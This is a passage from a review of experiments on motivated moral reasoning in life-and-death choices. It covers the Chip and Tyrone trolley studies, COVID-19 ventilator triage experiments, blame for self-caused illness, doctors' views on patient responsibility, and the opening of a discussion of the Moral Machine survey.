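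Suppose most readers of one version agree that it can be right to let one innocent person die to save several, while most readers of the other say that killing the innocent is never right. If the versions differ only in who dies, the victim's identity affected which principle people endorsed. If participants also insist that this feature of the victim is irrelevant, some of them are justifying their judgement with a principle that was influenced by something they say doesn't matter. This meets two parts of the three-part test, the hidden influence and the different stated reason. It also bears on the third, because a principle that changes with the victim can't have been a fixed starting point for the judgement.

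The method has to vary a feature that people would deny basing their judgement on. Race is a better candidate than moral character, which many people would happily cite as a reason. In *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, for instance, some participants learned that the person they might sacrifice used to steal cash from his sick grandmother's purse, and others that he used to slip money into it. Anyone who would rather sacrifice the thief can say so without inventing another reason.

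### Chip Ellsworth III and Tyrone Payton

The best-known experiments come from Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*. They began by asking 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should count when someone decides whether to harm one person for a greater good. Most students (87 per cent) said race should not count, and the same share ruled out nationality. But only 38 per cent ruled out age, and the students split almost evenly on health. Someone who openly gives the ventilator to the 34-year-old because she is younger is therefore using a feature that most of these students accept.

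Next, 88 students read a variant of the footbridge case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half read that the man was called Tyrone Payton and that the 100 belonged to the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The story never mentioned race. The students rated whether the act was justified and whether it was moral, and how far they agreed with three general statements about sacrificing innocent people for a better result. The researchers combined the five ratings into a single score for consequentialist judgement.

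Liberals scored higher when Chip died than when Tyrone did, while the more conservative students scored about the same for both. Uhlmann and his colleagues had predicted this kind of effect, reasoning that American liberals strongly dislike anti-Black prejudice and so would be reluctant to approve of killing a Black man.

Since the orchestras had changed along with the victim, the team also ran a version in which only the victim's name varied, with 96 Cornell undergraduates and 80 adults recruited in a public place in Southern California. In this story, a lifeboat will sink unless someone throws overboard a badly injured man who will die anyway. Liberals again accepted the sacrifice more readily when the man was named Chip, and the more conservative participants again showed no reliable difference.

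The Californian adults were also asked to guess the man's race, and 79 per cent of those who had read about Chip said White, while 64 per cent of those who had read about Tyrone said Black. When asked whether they would have answered differently if he had been of another race, 92 per cent said no. If race drove the result, some of the liberals who said no were wrong. The experiment can't show which ones, because a liberal who was willing to throw Chip overboard might have thrown Tyrone overboard too.

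Participants may also have been reacting to wealth rather than race. "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as White, and a dislike of inherited money would have produced the same difference. In that case, the participants' denials about race could have been accurate. The effect did hold among people who had guessed the intended race, but they presumably thought the name sounded rich too.

Alternatively, some liberals may think race should count, perhaps because they believe past injustice gives a Black man a stronger claim to protection. If so, they should be willing to treat the two men differently when they see both cases. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 Irvine students both footbridge stories, on separate pages, and told them not to turn back. Twenty-four students gave both stories the same score, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.98. Liberals who read about Tyrone first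 tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both. All 38 students wrote that race should play no part in such decisions.

The liberals' principle thus seemed to depend on which man they considered first, and they then applied it to the second. A triage committee could likewise decide its first case on instinct and then treat that decision as a precedent. Some of this consistency may be shallow, though, because people who see the same questions on two consecutive pages can just repeat their answers.

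### Civilian deaths in Iraq

The team chose the Iraq war, then in its early stages, as a case that would stir conservatives. They recruited 144 students, 46 from Irvine and 98 from California State University, Fresno. Half read that American commanders had attacked Iraqi insurgents, knowing that Iraqi civilians might die but not intending it. The other half read about insurgents who attacked American troops and killed American civilians. In both stories the leaders argued that sacrificing innocent people for a greater good is sometimes necessary. Conservatives endorsed this reasoning more when the dead were Iraqis, and liberals showed no reliable difference.

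This comparison is less clean than the lifeboat one because the attacker and the greater good for which the civilians died changed along with the victims. A conservative who believed that the American campaign would save many lives and that the insurgency would cost many could approve of one attack and condemn the other on a single consequentialist principle. Even if he were wrong about the war, he would be applying that principle consistently. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have needed to keep the attack fixed and change only the nationality of the people nearby.

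A later set of experiments does keep the attack fixed. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, 464 Americans read about a US pilot in Iraq who could bomb a farmhouse, killing an ISIS chemical-weapons maker and one other person. The researchers changed only what readers knew about the other person, who could be an innocent bystander, another combatant, someone with a tie to the enemy, or unknown. Readers found strikes more acceptable when the victims were unidentified. People could defend this distinction, though, since a stranger in a weapons maker's house may be helping him.

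General political differences don't explain Uhlmann's results. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, liberals tend to favour consequentialist answers more than conservatives do. In Uhlmann's Iraq study, however, conservatives favoured them more, and its coefficients imply that almost all of this gap came from the version in which Americans made the attack. How strongly people support a principle seems to depend a good deal on what it would permit.

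In their last study, Uhlmann and colleagues tried to create the preference. They had 92 students unscramble sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or words about diversity. Among those who then read about Iraqi victims, the patriotic group endorsed the attack more, averaging 4.17 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.59 for the diversity group. With American victims, the word lists made no reliable difference. Uhlmann and colleagues present this as especially convincing evidence that intuition drives moral judgement, but it is probably the least secure of their studies, because other researchers have since failed to reproduce several well-known results from this sort of word priming.

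### How far to trust these results

The table lists the four studies that compared liberals with conservatives. A negative coefficient means that people endorsed consequentialism less when the victim was Tyrone or, in the last row, when the victims were American. "Liberals" and "conservatives" are points on a fitted line, one standard deviation on either side of the sample's average. Because most of these samples leaned left, many of the "conservatives" were closer to the middle.

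| What changed | Participants | Liberals | Conservatives | p-value for the difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim and orchestra, footbridge | 88 | −0.40 (p = .002) | 0.01 (p = .93) | .03 |
| Victim's name, lifeboat | 176 | −0.19 (p = .02) | 0.05 (p = .54) | .03 |
| Which footbridge story came first | 38 | −0.43 (p = .05) | 0.25 (p = .24) | .03 |
| Attackers and civilian victims, Iraq | 144 | 0.16 (p = .24) | −0.35 (p = .01) | below .01 |

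A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers treat anything under .05 as significant. Three of the four main results here have p-values of .03, and the word-priming study has one of .05. Real effects usually produce smaller p-values. If each study had had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, about three quarters of the significant results should have had p-values below .01. Only one of the five did, which would happen about one time in fifty. The usual explanations are that weaker results went unpublished or that the researchers had some choice in how to analyse their data. Either would make the effect look larger and more dependable than it is, though the effect could still be real.

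The statistics in the study with 38 students also appear to treat the students' 76 sets of ratings as coming from separate people, although each student's two scores were nearly identical. Counting each student once would roughly halve the test statistic and raise the p-value to about .13. The finding that students were consistent across the two stories would still hold, but the result suggesting that the first victim's name set their principle would no longer be statistically significant.

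Another worry is that the researchers averaged agreement with general principles together with ratings of the particular act, when their claim is that the principles shift with the victim. If liberals had disliked the killing of Tyrone more but kept the same view of sacrifice in general, the average would still have moved. The items were correlated strongly enough that this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Still, separate results for the general statements, which the paper doesn't report, would have been much better evidence of motivated moral reasoning.

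No direct replication of the Chip and Tyrone experiments seems to have appeared, but Many Labs 2 did replicate the ordinary trolley comparison. Hauser and colleagues had found a gap of 2.50 standard deviations between judgements about diverting a train and pushing a man. Many Labs 2 found a gap of 1.35, about half the original but still very large. If the small effect in the lifeboat study shrank by half, it would no longer be easy to detect in samples like these. The race result is plausible but still needs a large preregistered test, in which researchers fix the analysis in advance.

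### Warmth, competence and brain scans

Mina Cikara and colleagues (2010) varied the social group of the people in a sacrificial dilemma. They drew on a theory of stereotypes that Fiske summarises in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006). People judge others by warmth, which covers apparent intentions such as friendliness and trustworthiness, and by competence, which covers apparent abilities such as intelligence and skill. Harris reports in *Dehumanizing Extreme Outgroups* that, in the United States and 12 other countries, researchers found groups seen as having every combination of high and low warmth and competence. Homeless people and addicts were among those seen as low in both.

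Cikara's participants judged cases in which one person dies to save five. Navarick and Moreno (2022) report in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* that participants found it most acceptable to sacrifice homeless people and least acceptable to save them. Participants were most willing to approve of the killing when it saved members of their own group, such as Americans, whom they saw as both warm and competent.

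So a stereotype can change the verdict while the numbers stay the same. The ratings can't show whether anyone rationalised, because they don't record what reasons people would have given. Few would want to say "he was only homeless", and in such a case they can always say "five lives outweigh one" instead. Someone could easily use that argument to sacrifice a homeless man and forget it when the five are homeless. But Cikara's results show only that the average verdicts varied as such a person's would.

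The team also scanned people's brains as they judged. When the choice was to sacrifice someone from a group seen as low in both warmth and competence to save members of their own group, several areas at the front of the brain became more active. Other research had linked these areas to resolving complicated trade-offs. Cikara and colleagues proposed that people felt torn and overrode their general aversion to such killings. If that is right, the decision still took effort despite people's contempt for the homeless, and the team could not have learned this from the ratings alone.

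However, the same brain area can be active for many reasons. One area that Cikara's team identified was the medial prefrontal cortex, and Harris treats activity there as a reliable sign that someone is thinking about other people. In his study, 10 participants looked at photographs of people from various groups and 12 looked at objects, to test the idea that viewers dehumanise the most despised groups. Activity in this area could therefore mean that Cikara's participants were weighing a trade-off, that they had begun to see the victim as a person, or both. They could also have been looking for a justification, since that takes thought too.

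Later work is more careful about what brain data can establish. In *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, people made choices about whom to save or harm and about money. Similar mathematical models fitted both kinds of choice, but the values people put on lives and on money, which the researchers inferred from those choices, showed up in clearly different brain areas. A scan can help locate where the brain represents how much a stranger's life matters to someone, but it can't show whether the reason the person gives afterwards is what led to the choice.

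### Choosing openly between patients

The dilemmas so far ask whether one person may kill another. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers reason to study choices much closer to the ventilator case, since doctors were facing them. *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases* (Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues, 2024) reports one large experiment of this type. The researchers recruited online workers, mostly in spring 2020, and analysed the answers of 2,296. Each participant considered 19 pairs of patients who needed the last ventilator. The patients in each pair differed in only one respect, and the instructions stressed that they had equal chances of survival. Participants could choose either patient or leave the decision to a random draw.

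When both patients arrived together, people picked a patient rather than a draw about half the time. When they picked one, they chose the patient the researchers had expected them to favour 74 per cent of the time. Only about 4 per cent of participants always chose the draw. Participants favoured the young over the old, and parents of small children over parents of grown ones. They particularly favoured health workers, perhaps because health workers are useful in a pandemic. Good behaviour also helped a patient, but the effect depended on the kind of behaviour. The draw was chosen by 62 per cent of participants when only one patient gave to charity, compared with 42 per cent when one patient evaded taxes.

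Participants showed only weak preferences by ethnicity, sex and religiosity, and mostly left those cases to the draw. *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of American and British adults during the second wave of the pandemic, similarly found that most respondents allocated ventilators on medical grounds, whatever the patient's race. When one patient's predicted survival was 10 per cent better, 72 per cent gave that patient the ventilator, and when predicted survival was equal, 83 per cent chose a coin toss.

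These results don't necessarily contradict Uhlmann's, because the designs differ. Gradwohl's participants saw both patients side by side, with ethnicity as the only difference, and could hardly have missed that the question was about ethnicity. Uhlmann's lifeboat readers saw one name and had nothing to compare it with, and the students who did see both Chip and Tyrone treated them alike. Someone who treats two patients equally when they differ only in race might still favour one of them when the file also mentions a job, an address and symptoms. Gradwohl and colleagues also concede that a wish to look good may have led participants to use the random draw more often for ethnicity and sex.

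The experiment mostly documents favouritism that people were willing to show. This differs from rationalisation, even where the favouritism is unfair. If the committee member says, "I chose her because she has two children," and would have chosen the man if the man had been the one with children, he has described his reason correctly. His colleagues may think that parenthood should not decide who lives, but they can argue with the reason he actually used. If he had cited her odds of survival instead, they could have spent an hour debating the medical evidence without addressing the real reason for his vote.

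Gradwohl's participants didn't write down their reasons, so their choices showed which feature they acted on but not why they thought it mattered. A person can be open about a preference and still be mistaken about the reasons for it. Participants preferred patients born and raised in the United States to refugees and to holders of work permits, and the latter two groups fared about equally badly against natives. This doesn't fit the respectable explanation that natives contribute more to society in the future, because work-permit holders can start contributing sooner than refugees and so should have done better. The researchers suggest that participants may have been thinking of taxes that natives or their parents had already paid, or may simply have favoured their own group.

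In two of the six rounds of data collection, Gradwohl's team also looked for hidden bias. Some participants read that one of the patients had arrived earlier and was already on the ventilator. They could leave it with that patient, move it to the other, or let a random draw decide. If the patient they liked less has the ventilator, a draw gives their favourite a 50% chance of getting it and looks fair, but if their favourite already has it, a draw can only reduce that patient's chance of keeping it. People who use a draw to hide their bias should therefore choose it more often when the less favoured patient is on the ventilator.

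Participants were not significantly more likely to choose a draw in one situation than in the other. The odds differed by a factor of only 1.17, which could easily be chance (p = .56), and the direction of the difference was opposite to the one expected. In both situations, participants asked for far fewer draws than when the patients arrived together, and mostly left the machine where it was. The researchers concluded that people had discriminated openly and had not used chance to disguise it.

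That is a fair reading of the draws, but participants could hide favouritism better by leaving the ventilator where it was. The odds that a patient kept the ventilator were almost three times as high when that patient was the favoured one. Someone who leaves it with a young mother can respectably say that doctors shouldn't take treatment away from a patient who already has it, yet the same person might have moved it if an 80-year-old had been using it. Gradwohl and colleagues count this asymmetry as open favouritism, and it was for those who moved the ventilator. Among those who left it with the favoured patient, we can't tell who was following a rule against withdrawing treatment and who would have dropped that rule for a different patient. The team also hadn't preregistered its analyses, and participants who could openly pick their favourite had little need to hide their preference.

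Participants' openness about single cases also doesn't mean they would support a matching policy. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, put general triage principles to 1,868 American residents in three preregistered experiments. Gradwohl and colleagues note that those residents largely rejected discriminatory policies, while participants in their own study favoured socially useful patients. The two samples contained different people, so the contrast doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent.

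### Relatives and strangers in the emergency department

Hospital staff are supposed to be impartial, and some evidence from cases where little was at stake suggests that such a role changes people's judgements. Navarick and Moreno describe an experiment in which two students, one of them a distant relative, ask a professor for an inconvenient appointment. People thought it morally better to help the stranger. When the choice was between neighbours moving into flats down the hall, with no professional duty involved, they thought it better to help the relative.

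Navarick and Moreno tested whether people stay impartial when a life is at stake by asking 431 college students to imagine running an emergency department after a mass shooting. Two patients would die without immediate care, but staff could give it to only one. The students rated how morally deserving each patient was and how likely they would be to choose that patient. They rated an 8-year-old girl higher on both scales than an 80-year-old woman, and their own daughter or cousin higher than an unknown teenager. The largest gap was between the gunman and the policeman who had stopped him.

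The gap between the policeman and the gunman needs no hidden cause, since anyone who thinks the gunman forfeited his claim to priority will say so. (Blame for one's own illness is less straightforward; the next section discusses it.) The result for the cousin is odder, because being a student's cousin doesn't make her more deserving than another girl with the same wounds, though he might reasonably feel loyalty to her and admit that he would save her first. People can distinguish what they would do from what they think is right. In another study that Navarick and Moreno cite, participants said they would be more likely to sacrifice one brother to save five brothers than one stranger to save five strangers, yet rated the two acts as equally wrong.

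The researchers then lowered the stakes. In the new scenario, two patients on a ward call for help getting to the bathroom at the same moment, but only one nurse is free. Both wear bracelets that mark them as likely to fall. When the bracelets signalled a high risk, the preference for the young girl over the old woman disappeared, and when they signalled a moderate risk, it reversed. This makes sense, since a fall is more dangerous at 80 than at 8. At moderate risk, the cousin also stopped seeming more deserving than the stranger. If kinship really made someone more deserving, it should have counted on the ward as well.

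The simplest explanation is that students wanted their cousin to live and that this wish shaped their ratings of what she deserved. That would be motivated moral reasoning, but nobody asked the students to explain their ratings. Some may have used "deserving" to mean only that she was the one they felt bound to help.

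## Experiments on patients blamed for their illness

Blame is harder to study than kinship or race because many people would say that a smoker deserves treatment less for having smoked, whereas few would say that a girl deserves it more for being their cousin. Suppose the triage committee learns that the 34-year-old woman smoked heavily for 15 years, and a member now prefers the 71-year-old man. He may be giving his real reason if he says she brought her illness on herself. If he says her lungs won't recover, he may be right, or he may be punishing her and presenting it as a medical opinion.

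A patient's smoking is a deservingness cue, a piece of information that prompts a judgement about whether someone merits help. The psychologist Bernard Weiner explained the effect of such cues in his attribution theory. When people see someone in trouble, they consider what caused it and whether the person could have controlled that cause. If they think the cause was controllable, they hold the person responsible and become angry, which makes them less willing to help. Otherwise, they feel sympathy and help. Gollust and Lynch (2011), in *Who Deserves Health Care?*, describe blame as the thought that someone is responsible combined with the anger that accompanies it.

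People who refuse to help a patient because they blame him for his illness, and give that as their reason, are not rationalising. They would be rationalising if they refused first and blamed him afterwards. The psychologist Melvin Lerner's just-world theory describes how that could happen. Lerner thought that people want to believe everyone gets what they deserve, so an innocent person's suffering disturbs them. Helping would remove the disturbance, but if they can't help, or helping demands too much of them, they may persuade themselves that the victim deserved it.

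The researchers who devised the scenario of the thief with the sick grandmother ran four studies with 1,116 people, looking for signs that people think less of innocent victims in order to feel better about their fate. If so, participants might find an innocent person easier to sacrifice. In one dilemma, a firefighter can save five people by smashing in a wall, which will trap and kill a sixth. Some participants read that the sixth person had started the fire for fun. In all four studies, participants were more reluctant to sacrifice an innocent person than a guilty one.

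The researchers also asked how far participants agreed with statements such as "I feel that people get what they deserve." In the first two studies, those who agreed more strongly were more willing to cause harm and cared less about how much good it did. The third study found no such link, and in the fourth the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. These results support Lerner only weakly, but participants could spare the victim by doing nothing, so they had little need to decide that he deserved to die. A better test would vary whether people can help a patient and then measure how much they blame him.

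### Lazy or unlucky

The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen has argued that people judge who deserves help by a mental shortcut he calls the deservingness heuristic. In *Social Welfare as Small‐Scale Help* (2012), he proposes that people sort welfare recipients into the lazy and the unlucky, and think about a national welfare system as if they were helping someone in a small group.

Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012), in *Who Deserves Help?*, trace the shortcut to life in foraging bands. Hunters often came home with nothing, and at other times killed more than their families could eat or store. Sharing protected everyone against the bad days, but it also let people eat without ever contributing. On this view, natural selection favoured people who could spot such cheats. An honest hunter might be unlucky or unskilled, so people came to judge others by their effort rather than their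 success. Compassion motivated them to help those who did their part, and anger motivated them to pressure those who did not.

In four studies in the United States and Denmark, Petersen and colleagues found that beliefs about how hard welfare recipients look for work affected anger and compassion rather than anxiety, contempt or disgust. These emotions appeared to link the beliefs to opinions about welfare, regardless of people's ideology. In 48 of 49 countries surveyed, people who attributed poverty to laziness were significantly more opposed to government efforts to reduce it. Grand, Fink and Tiemann (2023) ran a survey experiment in 23 countries that varied benefit claimants' control over their situation, their level of need and their past contributions. These cues consistently affected how willing people were to enforce policies for getting claimants into work.

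The response is clearly widespread, and the emotions fit the pattern the evolutionary account predicts. But this doesn't establish that the response evolved, because every society that shares things has to deal with people who take advantage, so parents everywhere could teach their children to resent those who do. These tests were also about poverty and unemployment, not illness.

### Sympathy for the sick

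In *The Deservingness Heuristic and the Politics of Health Care*, Jensen and Petersen (2017) expect people to judge illness differently. Our ancestors mostly fell ill through infections and injuries, which could happen to anyone. If the mind adapted to those conditions, people should tend to see the sick as unlucky even now, when many illnesses are related to how people live.

To look for this tendency, Jensen and Petersen used implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words or pictures when two categories share a response key. People who associate sickness with bad luck should sort faster when those two share a key. In their summary of the work, *The Politics of Health Care and the Psychology of Issue Differences*, they report that participants generally associated sick people with circumstances beyond their control, but showed no such agreement about the unemployed.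 They also found that in the United States, Japan and Denmark, people's views of the unemployed depended heavily on their political ideology, while their views of the sick did not.

A fast association can come from experience as well as from evolution. Most of the illnesses children see are nobody's fault, and adults tell them so. The summary also overstates how firm sympathy for the sick is when it reports that people still thought them deserving after reading arguments that their illness was their own fault. Halling, Christensen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deservingness at the frontline* that information about fault reduced support for the sick in Jensen and Petersen's own experiments, though less than it reduced support for the unemployed. Participants were also less willing to help people with obesity or smoking-related bronchitis than people with cancer or asthma.

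If people usually feel sympathy first for a sick person, a harsh verdict on a smoker may not be an intuition. The committee member might have felt sorry for the woman, then remembered her smoking and reasoned his way to refusing her. Sympathy for sick people in general can't settle his choice, because both patients are sick and he has one ventilator.

### Blame without much loss of help

Gollust and Lynch tested the effect of fault in a national survey of American adults. About 1,340 people read about Ralph, a 40-year-old with heart disease who works full time but can't afford insurance or his medical bills. The researchers varied whether Ralph smoked or had a father with heart disease, and whether he was Black or White. In a parallel story about Chuck, who has diabetes, they varied whether he ate a lot of processed food or had a father with diabetes, and whether he was working class or middle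 class. Participants rated how much each man was to blame and how far he, rather than society, should pay for his care.

Halling and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with more than 1,000 caseworkers in Danish job centres, who decide whether to help or penalise unemployed people. The caseworkers read about Mathias, who had missed three days of a work placement without giving notice. He blamed severe headaches from long COVID, and his doctor thought this likely. Some caseworkers read that Mathias had caught the virus while shopping, and others that he had caught it at a big New Year's party, just after the Danish authorities had urged people to cancel such plans.

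| Who, and what the researchers changed | Effect on blame or responsibility | Effect on help |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph: smoking instead of family history | 2.73 points more | Should pay more, by 1.02 points |
| Chuck: poor diet instead of family history | 1.98 points more | Should pay more, by 0.22 points (could be chance) |
| Mathias: party instead of shopping | 3.94 points more | Extra help down by 0.05 points, willingness to penalise up by 0.22 (both could be chance) |

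All the scales had ten or eleven points. In each case, being at fault made people blame the man a good deal more, but changed his treatment much less, or not at all. The step in Weiner's sequence from blaming someone to refusing to help therefore seems to fail easily.

Halling and colleagues suggest several explanations for their result. Caseworkers may have professional norms of impartiality, and Danes may have felt that nobody should be worse off for having caught COVID-19. Fault for an infection may also have little bearing on whether to excuse an absence months later. The party-goer's average responsibility rating was only 4.7 out of 10, so many caseworkers may not have thought him very blameworthy. In an analysis the team had not planned, the youngest and least experienced caseworkers were less willing to help the party-goer than the shopper, while the oldest and most experienced were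 more willing. Experience may weaken the effect of blame, but the analysis needs repeating.

Gollust and Lynch's first experiment also came close to testing for rationalisation. They suspected that people who would not openly deny help to a Black man might do so if his smoking gave them an excuse. Smoking should then have counted more heavily against a Black Ralph than against a White one, but it did not. The estimated difference in how much he should pay was 0.04 points, in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The experiment could have missed an effect of about half a point, given its margin of error, and naming Ralph's race may have put participants on their guard. Still, the result does not support the idea that people used smoking as a cover for prejudice.

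When Gollust and Lynch controlled for how much participants blamed Ralph, smoking no longer increased the amount they thought he should pay. Gollust and Lynch conclude that blame explains the effect, as Weiner would expect. But they measured blame only by asking participants about it, so someone who first decided that Ralph should pay, and then blamed him to justify this, could have given the same two answers.

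In a third experiment, participants read that one group of Americans lives five years less than another, and chose the main cause from a list. Those who chose personal behaviour supported government health insurance less than those who blamed discrimination or a failing health or economic system, by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers allowed for ideology and party. But people who chose inborn biology also supported it less, by 0.53 points. Nobody controls their genes, so on Weiner's theory these people should have been sympathetic. Perhaps people who blame a failing system have more reason to want the government to act. Some opponents of government insurance may also have chosen whichever cause made it seem less necessary, which would be motivated reasoning.

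### Breaking a rule knowingly

In a survey in Israel, researchers asked 122 nurses and nursing students whom they would treat first after a car crash that had killed two children. Unlike Ralph, Chuck and Mathias, the driver who caused the crash had to compete with another patient for treatment. He always had the worst injuries, but immediate treatment could save him. Under the usual rule of triage, which is based only on medical need, he always came first. The researchers changed only the reason for the crash.

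If the driver had suddenly lost consciousness, 91 per cent of respondents would have treated him before the injured person in the other car. The figure was about the same if he was a volunteer hurrying to give first aid, but it fell to 68 per cent if he was drunk and 41 per cent if he was a terrorist who had rammed the car on purpose. Medical need was the same in each case, so fault affected the answers.

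In the terrorist's case, 71 per cent of participants said that medical ethics required treating him first. At least 30 per cent must therefore have believed that the rule favoured him and chosen the other patient anyway. They were breaking a rule they could state correctly, which is very different from failing to notice what had influenced them. When all participants were asked what their own conscience and worldview recommended, only 30 per cent put the terrorist first.

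Another result, however, could reflect rationalisation. Of the 42 people who were sure they would treat the victim first, 71 per cent thought that caregivers' conscience should have a significant role in the decision. None of the 13 who were sure they would treat the terrorist first thought so. Perhaps those who favoured a role for conscience already held that view and chose accordingly. But some may have wanted to treat the victim first and then adopted a view of conscience that allowed it. To find out, the researchers could ask the same people about a nurse who feels bound by conscience to treat the terrorist first in a hospital where the rule favours victims. Anyone who really believes that conscience should decide would have to let her treat the terrorist first.

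### What doctors say about responsibility

Doctors' views on fault matter more than most people's, because doctors decide whom to refer and treat. Everett, Maslen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 428 doctors in Britain and 1,141 in Norway for *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility*. Two Norwegian government committees had considered responsibility for illness as a criterion for priority and rejected it. British National Health Service guidance also forbids unjustifiably disadvantaging patients because of their lifestyle.

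Many doctors nevertheless thought that healthcare priority should depend on patients' responsibility for their illness, including 40 per cent of those surveyed in Britain and 37 per cent in Norway. When the statement concerned scarce organs, agreement rose to 44 per cent in Britain and 52 per cent in Norway. The British figures may not be typical, because only 6 per cent of the doctors invited there agreed to take part, whereas three quarters of those invited in Norway responded.

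The doctors also chose between two patients in each of three cases. The remaining doctors in the table below would have tossed a coin or did not know.

| Patient whose behaviour contributed | Other patient | Chose the first (Norway, Britain) | Chose the second (Norway, Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure from alcohol, sober for a year | Liver failure from another disease | 1%, 4% | 50%, 37% |
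| Bleeding after repeated self-harm | Bleeding after an accident with a saw | 2%, 3% | 72%, 66% |
| Emphysema, still smoking, otherwise healthy | Emphysema from a genetic condition, in poor health | 20%, 25% | 47%, 54% |

Everett and colleagues wrote that prognosis had not outweighed responsibility in any of these cases. This claim is too strong, because none of the cases clearly separates the two. The man with alcohol-related disease is assumed to stay sober, but a doctor might reasonably fear that he won't. The smoker's general health is good, but he might ruin the new lung. The woman with the saw injury has lost a hand, and some doctors may have thought her case more urgent. Everett and colleagues recognise this last possibility and note that they did not ask doctors for their reasons. The choices are therefore consistent with a belief about what patients deserve, a concern about prognosis,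 or both.

If these doctors do believe that some patients deserve treatment less than others, the setting may affect how they express it. They can say on a survey form that smokers should have lower priority, as more than half in each country did, but on a hospital ward where the rules forbid considering lifestyle, they would have to give a medical reason or keep quiet. A survey could therefore find very little rationalisation among doctors who rationalise regularly at work.

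### Responsibility as a considered principle

People who count fault against a patient may be applying a principle they would defend on reflection. Luck egalitarians hold that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others because of factors beyond their control, and that the state should aim to correct only that kind of inequality. Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen developed the view in the 1980s. Tsiakiri (2025) defends its use in healthcare in *Will Responsibility Save the Day?*. Since public money and hospital beds are limited, a luck egalitarian can argue that a patient who took no avoidable risk has a stronger claim to treatment than one who did.

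Critics object that doctors can rarely tell how much of an illness a patient's choices caused, and that the policy could treat imprudent people very harshly. The British doctors in Everett's study partly shared the first worry. On average, they attributed only about a third of the influence on unhealthy behaviour to free choice, and the rest to upbringing, environment and biology. These objections to the principle don't show that the people who cite it are rationalising.

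Some of the doctors' answers seem to follow from a principle. In Britain, 61 per cent would give lower priority to patients who had broken an agreement to change their lifestyle, while 40 per cent would generally take responsibility for an illness into account. This difference makes sense if doctors care about what patients knew and could control, because a patient who signed an agreement had fair warning. If doctors simply disliked smokers and drinkers, a broken agreement should make little difference to them.

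Other answers fit the principle badly. Most doctors in both countries would count smoking, heavy drinking and drug use against a patient, but not injuries from high-risk sports. Yet a climber usually knows the danger and chooses it freely, while many smokers and drug users are addicted. A consistent luck egalitarian should count the climber's choice against them at least as heavily. Doctors may instead have thought that smokers benefit less from treatment, or they may have generally disapproved of smoking and drugs. Deterrence is another possible motive. British doctors who were more willing to accept harm for the greater good were also more willing to consider patients' responsibility, and Everett and colleagues think these doctors hoped such policies would discourage unhealthy behaviour.

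Rationalisation is therefore only one of several explanations, and so far not the best supported. People in these experiments often said openly that they believed in desert, and much of the evidence for hidden judgements about desert fits an honest concern about prognosis equally well. But a doctor could sincerely accept luck egalitarianism and still refuse smokers out of distaste. Whether she also refused injured climbers, who chose to take a risk too, would help to show which motive was at work.

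### Telling desert from prognosis

Researchers usually leave out patients' chances of survival, as in a survey from Spain. In *Who shall live and who shall die?*, Bartolomé Peral, Dülmer and colleagues (2025) asked 876 people about priority for COVID-19 patients who differed in age, smoking, vaccination, family duties, origin and social class. Vaccination and smoking had the most influence. The researchers had included both as measures of a patient's responsibility, but a respondent who cared only about survival could also have favoured vaccinated non-smokers.

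A better study would vary fault and the stated chance of survival separately, as the ventilator example did with age and survival. The blamed and blameless patients would have the same disease and, apart from the stated chance of survival, the same likely future. For example, one patient might have damaged his lungs by smoking and the other by working in a dusty mine, and both might have since stopped. Some participants would see two patients with equal chances of survival, while others would see a smoker with a 70 per cent chance and a miner with a 40 per cent chance. All participants would choose between the patients and then explain their choice. Comparing the groups would help show whether people were responding to fault or to the chance of survival.

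| Basis of the choice | Equal chances | Smoker's chances much better | Reason people give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis | No preference for either | Choose the smoker | Survival, in both versions |
| Desert, stated openly | Choose the miner | Often still choose the miner | The smoker's fault |
| Desert presented as prognosis | Choose the miner | Often still choose the miner | Survival at first, then something else |

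To identify individuals who rationalise, researchers would need to give each person many cases, estimate the weight that person gives to fault and to survival, and compare it with the weight the person reports giving. They should spread the cases out and vary other details, so that participants don't notice the pattern and adjust their answers.

Even this design could miss bias in how doctors estimate survival. Blame might lead a doctor to underestimate a smoker's chances and then refuse him treatment because of that estimate. Her stated reason would be true, but blame would have distorted the estimate behind it. If researchers told her the exact chance of survival, she would not need to estimate it, so this bias would not show. To detect it, they would have to give doctors identical test results with different causes of illness, ask them to estimate survival, and check the estimates against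 what had happened to similar patients.

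## Surveys of whom people would save, and how the question changes the answer

Someone who writes a triage policy can't run an experiment on every clause. Asking many people whom they would save, and building their answers into the rules, is easier. This works if people already hold the values the researchers are looking for. They should then give matching answers to equivalent questions, and give the same answers a week later. If they work out an answer only when asked, the wording, the options and even the day could affect it. Hall's park experiment gave some reason to suspect this, since people defended the reverse of ratings they had made minutes earlier.

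Whether people already have a view may also depend on the question. A committee member may be sure that a hospital should save more lives rather than fewer, yet never have considered how many 71-year-old patients would equal one 34-year-old until he has to enter a number on a form.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made on a website. Each session presented 13 accidents in which a car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

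The site ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. The team studied nine features: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

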